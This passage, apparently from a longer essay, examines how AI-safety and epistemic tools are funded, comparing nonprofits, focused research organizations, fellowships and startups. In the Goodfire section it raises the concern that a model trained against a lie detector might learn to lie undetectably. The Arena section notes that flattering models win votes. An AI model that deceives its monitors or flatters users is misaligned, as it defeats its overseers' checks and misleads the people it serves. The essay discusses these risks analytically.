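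The service is cheap for its size. ISRG budgeted about $3.6 million for 2019, when Let's Encrypt served some 150 million websites, which works out to about 2.4 cents per website. According to a forum post about the *2024 ISRG Annual Report*, ISRG had 27 staff, some of whom work on other projects, and Let's Encrypt served more than 500 million domain names. Charitable contributions from people and organizations fund all of ISRG's work, according to its *Annual Reports*.

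The sponsors have included browser makers and hosting companies, which have a private reason to contribute because they benefit when the web is safer. A browser maker with a billion users may gain more from free certificates than its contribution costs, even if its rivals pay nothing. Bob and Sally, by contrast, each valued the radio station at less than it cost, so neither would build it alone.

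ISRG has also made choices that a company might have avoided. It held the email addresses of millions of website owners, which a business could have used to sell them other products. In June 2025 it stopped storing the addresses, deleted those it already had and ended its reminders about expiring certificates, partly for privacy and partly to save money. Owners who renewed their certificates by hand lost a useful service.

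ISRG's other main project, Prossimo, replaces important programs with versions written in languages that prevent common memory errors. Heartbleed was an error of this kind in OpenSSL, which one of the new programs, Rustls, is meant to replace. ISRG paid for much of Rustls's development, and in 2025 the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, adopted it as a supported project. A safer version of sudo, the program that lets users run commands with an administrator's powers, reached the Ubuntu operating system that year, three years after the work began. Both tools were taken up by organizations with their own reasons to keep them working. ISRG also reports receiving public money, including €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers.

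Let's Encrypt had advantages that few epistemic tools share. Websites were already paying for certificates, so ISRG knew there was demand. A browser can check a certificate in a fraction of a second, and the check isn't politically contentious. The public reliability record would need a person or an AI system to judge every entry, and some of the people judged would object.

### Teams with one goal and a time limit

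Some work is too large for a university laboratory and earns too little for a company. Few journals would publish a paper on two years of work to make a program faster and easier to install. Wikipedia's *Convergent Research* describes focused research organizations (FROs) as nonprofits with fairly large teams, organized like companies, that take on projects unlikely to yield publishable results or early profits. Adam Marblestone, who leads the nonprofit Convergent Research, told the Federation of American Scientists that his organization had launched ten FROs.

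One of the ten develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and the FRO took over its development in 2023 with a roughly five-year plan. MIT reported that Google DeepMind had used Lean to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medallist. The same kind of checking can prove that software does what it should, and IFP expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper.

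Donors have continued to support Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib Receive 10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* announced a $10 million gift to the Lean FRO and to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proofs. The gift is only part of Lean's funding, but investors have put far more into companies that build on Lean. Harmonic, whose AI writes proofs in Lean, raised $220 million in 2025. Lean is free, so Harmonic doesn't have to pay for its upkeep.

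Lean's five years end in about 2028, and the free-rider model predicts that each company will wait for another to take over. But Lean has only a few large commercial users, and each would lose a lot if Lean were no longer maintained. They might share the cost, as the sponsors of Let's Encrypt do.

An FRO can also lead to a company. Two founders of Forest Neurotech, an FRO that worked on ultrasound devices for the brain, helped start Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI.

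The research costs far more than the organization that launches it. Good Ventures' *Convergent Research* (2025) records a two-year, $1.1 million grant for Convergent's general support. In April 2026, Convergent Research (2026) announced two new British FROs with ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. According to BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026), ARIA is providing £21 million for the pair.

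Those two will study connections in living brains and ecology. Marblestone's list of fields for the earlier ones includes microbes, ocean carbon and astronomy, and neither list includes forecasting, fact-checking or deliberation. An FRO suits a goal that engineers can finish, such as a seal for AI chips or an inspection program that reveals only whether a rule was broken. It suits the reliability record less well, because politicians make new claims every day and the record would always need updating.

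### The fellowship and its projects

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran its fellowship on AI for human reasoning as an incubator. Stipends for the 30 fellows cost between $750,000 and $1.5 million. FLF planned to invite fellows to present their work to possible funders, including FLF itself, and said it might help some fellows launch organizations.

One fellow built an AI agent for scenario planning, a method military strategists developed during the Cold War to prepare for several possible futures at once. *Deep Future*, the developer's own account, describes how the agent works. A user asks a question, such as what cancer research will look like in ten years. The agent gathers current trends, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and combines the most important uncertain ones into four or more possible futures. It also lists early signs that would suggest which future was coming.

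The developer claimed that the agent could do several days of analysis in 15 minutes, though not as well as an experienced facilitator. The next step was to work with a limited number of "founding partners" while other people joined a waiting list. The account doesn't mention what the partners would pay. If the partners are businesses that keep their scenarios private, Deep Future may develop the way Elicit did.

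When a reader later asked about projects offering scenario planning on demand, Forethought pointed to Deep Future. FLF, the first donor, still funds at least some of the surviving projects, but Forethought did not name them or say how much they received. FLF had not decided whether to run more fellowships.

A year after announcing the fellowship, FLF tried offering a prize. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) announced about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable records of evidence that other people can check and extend. They thought existing tools mostly produced results suited to a single user. Entrants had to try their methods on the origin of COVID-19, the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and the health effects of eating eggs.

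The organizers estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would be offered further paid work. They also expect FLF to use the tools when it decides what to fund, and said this could affect millions of dollars a year. FLF would then be a user as well as a donor, and would notice if a tool stopped being useful.

Other programmes offer less money. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, advertised a $1 million pool of cash and computing credits, with grants typically of $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days for grantees to build a working prototype. Atlas Computing wants to create whole organizations for neglected problems such as protecting model weights, but Miyazono (2026) said in *Atlas Computing updates* that it was still recruiting and raising money for the plan.

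Short grants are good for finding out whether an idea works at all, but continuing a project costs much more. Employing all 30 FLF fellows for a year at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million, at least three times what their stipends cost. FLF could reasonably continue only a few of the projects, provided it can tell which ones people need.

### The case for companies

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, argues in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that companies should do much more of this work. BlueDot has an interest in the argument because it also runs an incubator, and one of the essay's two writers was starting an AI safety company.

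BlueDot's first argument is about money. It puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and notes that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety donors give in a year. But Flapping Airplanes is developing AI models that learn from less data, so its funding round is weak evidence of how much investors would invest in a protective tool.

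Irregular and Goodfire are better comparisons. Irregular, which tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks, raised $80 million in 2025. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, announced a $150 million funding round in February 2026. Investors will evidently back some work that AI safety researchers care about. Both companies have customers who can use the results privately.

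BlueDot also argues that revenue is a test of usefulness. A research group can survive for years by persuading donors and other researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses it. A company with no sales soon has to change its product or close, and other people can learn from its failure. Similarly, other advocates of safety startups suggest that when a problem is too large for anyone to measure progress on, founders should work on a smaller part of it and use customers' reactions as the measure.

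A safety technique can spread further as a product than as a paper. A manager who doesn't follow AI safety research may still buy software that stops an AI agent from deleting files. BlueDot adds that governments can require a safety measure more easily once companies can buy it, which is consistent with audit laws creating demand for tools.

The essay also argues that markets don't always fill profitable gaps quickly. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe didn't start offering programmers an easy way to accept payments until 2010. If a gap would otherwise last ten years, a founder who filled it early would be very valuable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect much shorter delays for fashionable AI tools, and faster programming makes a gap that long less likely now.

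BlueDot's historical examples are less persuasive. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, and Cloudflare protects the websites of journalists and activists free of charge. Both companies had income from other business to pay for this, which a startup whose only product is a public good does not have.

### When a donor disappears

A company can have many possible investors, while much of the money for AI safety comes from a few donors. The FTX Future Fund is the best-known example of the danger of relying on so few. It started in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had committed about $160 million by September. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

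FTX's bankruptcy administrators also tried to recover donations that recipients had already received, including $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which could keep the money, and the administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024. A company can carry on when an investor fails because the shares pass to someone else, but a nonprofit whose donor fails may lose the next payment and have to return the last one.

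Companies are still vulnerable to losing a few customers. Logically collapsed after losing two, while Full Fact survived the loss of Google's money with the help of other donors. Full Fact's several sources of money protected it better than investors protected Logically.

Solvent donors can also withdraw funding. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding several fields, including research on whether AI systems could have morally important interests. The decision covered whole fields, so even a group doing excellent work could lose its support.

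### What customers and donors ask for

The main objection to companies is that most customers buy what helps them soon and have no particular interest in protecting civilization. BlueDot concedes that many startups founded for safety will drift toward making AI more capable or into faster-growing markets. One reader of its essay advised founders to begin with security, because businesses already fear attacks and will pay for protection. This advice makes commercial sense, but it would lead more founders into the part of the field that investors already favour.

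BlueDot replies that nonprofits drift from their missions too, because their researchers want to publish at prestigious conferences, their managers want larger organizations, and both need to please grant-makers. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, appealed to the public for money in May 2025 because it was about to run out. Its director argued that donors to AI governance gave too much to research and too little to advocacy. A donor who disagreed might say that the group had failed to persuade anyone, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right.

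Critics of the company route think that pressure from customers distorts a project much more than pressure from donors. Donors to an existential-security tool usually want it to work, so they distort the project mainly when their judgement is poor. Customers may not care about the tool's original purpose at all. A founder might therefore do better to approach donors first and start a company only if they refuse.

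The extra money may still make up for a lot of drift. Suppose a nonprofit raises $1.5 million and spends 80% of it, or $1.2 million, on work that serves its purpose. A company that raises $20 million can match that by spending only 6% of its budget on the same purpose. But suppose the company also spends $5 million on making AI more capable, and each of those dollars does half as much harm as a useful dollar does good. It then needs to spend $3.7 million on useful work, or about 19% of its budget, to match the nonprofit.

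BlueDot also suggests that drift can be healthy, because a founder may have been wrong about what people needed. That is a good reason to change a product that nobody would use even for free. But investors would push the makers of the reliability record just as hard to change it, because a useful tool whose beneficiaries don't pay can sell as poorly as a useless one.

A nonprofit can get the feedback that sales would provide by offering its tool free and counting who comes back. Let's Encrypt has no sales, but its staff know within hours if websites stop renewing their certificates. The lack of feedback that BlueDot criticizes is mostly a problem for organizations that publish research and never run a service. A company that lived on investment for years without customers would have the same problem.

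Founders can try to protect their company's purpose by law. In a public benefit corporation, the form that Elicit and Metaculus chose, directors must balance a stated public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to give up the status, and the people a fact-checker is meant to inform have no vote.

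### Companies and nonprofits that changed in 2025 and 2026

The table lists some recent cases. They are well-known organizations, so they can't show how often such changes happen.

| Organization | Original form | What happened | Effect on the tool or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Company | Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase in July 2025 | Its AI security tools joined a larger company's products |
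| Humanloop | Company | Anthropic hired its team in August 2025 | Its software for testing AI applications closed in September |
| Fakespot | Company, which Mozilla bought in 2023 | Mozilla ended the service in July 2025 | Shoppers lost a free tool for spotting fake reviews |
| Goodfire | Company | Raised $150m in February 2026 | It now also wants to use its research to shape how models learn |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Three researchers left to found Mechanize in April 2025 | Epoch continued, while Mechanize aims to automate all work |
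| OpenAI | Nonprofit | Reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025 | The nonprofit kept formal control and about a quarter of the shares |

Between April and September 2025, larger security companies agreed to buy at least six AI security startups, including Protect AI, Lakera, CalypsoAI and Prompt Security. These purchases don't seem to have changed the startups' purpose much, because both the startups and their buyers sold protection to businesses. The tools may even have reached more customers. But a founder who hoped that such a company would later work on containing far more capable AI no longer controls that decision.

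Humanloop's customers lost their tool because its team was worth more to Anthropic than the product. The same could happen to a small company that makes a good epistemic tool. Its engineers would know how to make AI systems more accurate, and an AI company might hire them all and shut down the tool. That might improve the AI company's assistant, but users would lose an independent tool.

Fakespot is the closest of these cases to the public reliability record. It was a free tool that estimated how many of a product's online reviews were genuine. Its owner, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a nonprofit foundation, but it still needed a way to fund Fakespot and closed it because it couldn't find a sustainable way to run it.

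Goodfire's case is harder to judge. It announced new funding and, on the same day, published its plan to use an understanding of a model's internal workings to guide training. Supporters think this could give developers much finer control over what a model learns. Critics worry that training a model against a tool that detects its faults could teach it to evade the tool. A model penalized whenever a detector finds signs of lying could learn to stop lying, or to lie without producing those signs. In the second case, the detector would also stop working. The plan could be a change of purpose under commercial pressure or the founders' honest view of how to make AI safe, and the timing doesn't show which it is.

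The two nonprofits in the table support BlueDot's claim that every structure has its own temptations. OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to work without needing to make a profit, but found it couldn't raise enough in donations to compete. Epoch AI studies trends in AI for the public, and some of its staff used what they had learned to start a company that many of Epoch's supporters disliked. Donors can't prevent this by restricting how a nonprofit spends their money, because its employees can still leave.

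Irregular, by contrast, raised money from ordinary venture investors and continued its original work of testing models for dangerous capabilities on behalf of AI developers. It kept that purpose because developers were already willing to pay to learn what their models can do before releasing them.

### Testing tools that other people build

A builder's incentives affect an epistemic tool through thousands of small decisions about what to optimize, who gets access and how much to charge. This is one reason Forethought suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money should test the tools that richer organizations build.

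The costs support this idea. Suppose a fact-checking system costs $20 million to build, and an evaluator pays experts $100 each to check 2,000 claims. The test costs $200,000, and the evaluator can use it on ten rival systems. Developers could train their systems on the claims after publication, so the evaluator would need new claims for each round. Even so, yearly tests for a decade would cost $2 million, a tenth of the cost of building one system.

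An evaluator needs to stay independent of the companies it tests. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It didn't disclose until after the first version was released that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems. It later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributing mathematicians. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for early access, which they can refuse.

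Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows a different problem. It ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. Because the votes measure which answers people like, a flattering model can do well. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May.

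Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site had let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 were equally good and only luck separated their scores, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above their true level on average. Arena disputed the paper's conclusions. The testing took place before the site became a company, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation.

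Evaluators also need to know the right answers. In 2024, two people debated the origin of COVID-19 for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both expert judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals. According to Sourbut and Jacobson, the results of six independent analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude.

Small decisions about evidence can produce enormous differences of this kind. If one study makes a theory ten times more likely, an analyst who treats three newspaper reports of the study as separate evidence will conclude that the theory is a thousand times more likely.

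An evaluator could test for that mistake without knowing where the virus came from, by giving a tool several reports of the same study and checking whether it counts them once. The evaluator could also check whether the tool's quotations match their sources and whether its conclusion changes when a user complains. A tool could pass all these tests and still be wrong, but one that failed them would be hard to trust on any disputed question.

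Some buyers might pay for such tests. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys the products it tests and earns much of its income from subscribers. People subscribe because they are about to buy a car or a washing machine. A ministry choosing between forecasting services has a similar reason to want an independent comparison, but a citizen using a free assistant has much less reason to want one.

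### Who pays after the first grant

Wikipedia is the strongest evidence that donors can support an epistemic tool for a long time, although it is not an AI tool. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, spends about $180 million a year, most of it from small gifts by millions of readers. It therefore depends less on any single donor than a nonprofit with one large donor does. Volunteers write and check the articles. Let's Encrypt also relies on volunteers, and ISRG credits those on its support forum with keeping many frustrated users from giving up.

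Smaller tools have lasted when someone who depended on them could help pay for their upkeep. Browser makers need working certificates, AI companies need Lean, and Ubuntu's developers need a safe version of sudo. But no large organization depended on Fakespot's ratings, and the online shops whose reviews it rated had little reason to save it. Shoppers could have paid a dollar or two each, but few tools have enough loyal users to cover their costs that way.

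A tool can lose even loyal users when other products deliver its information to the public. Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and attributed the fall partly to AI systems and search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's articles. People who never visit the site don't see its requests for donations. The foundation has responded by selling large companies faster and more convenient access to its articles, which remain free to everyone else. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers, though the service provides only a small part of its income.
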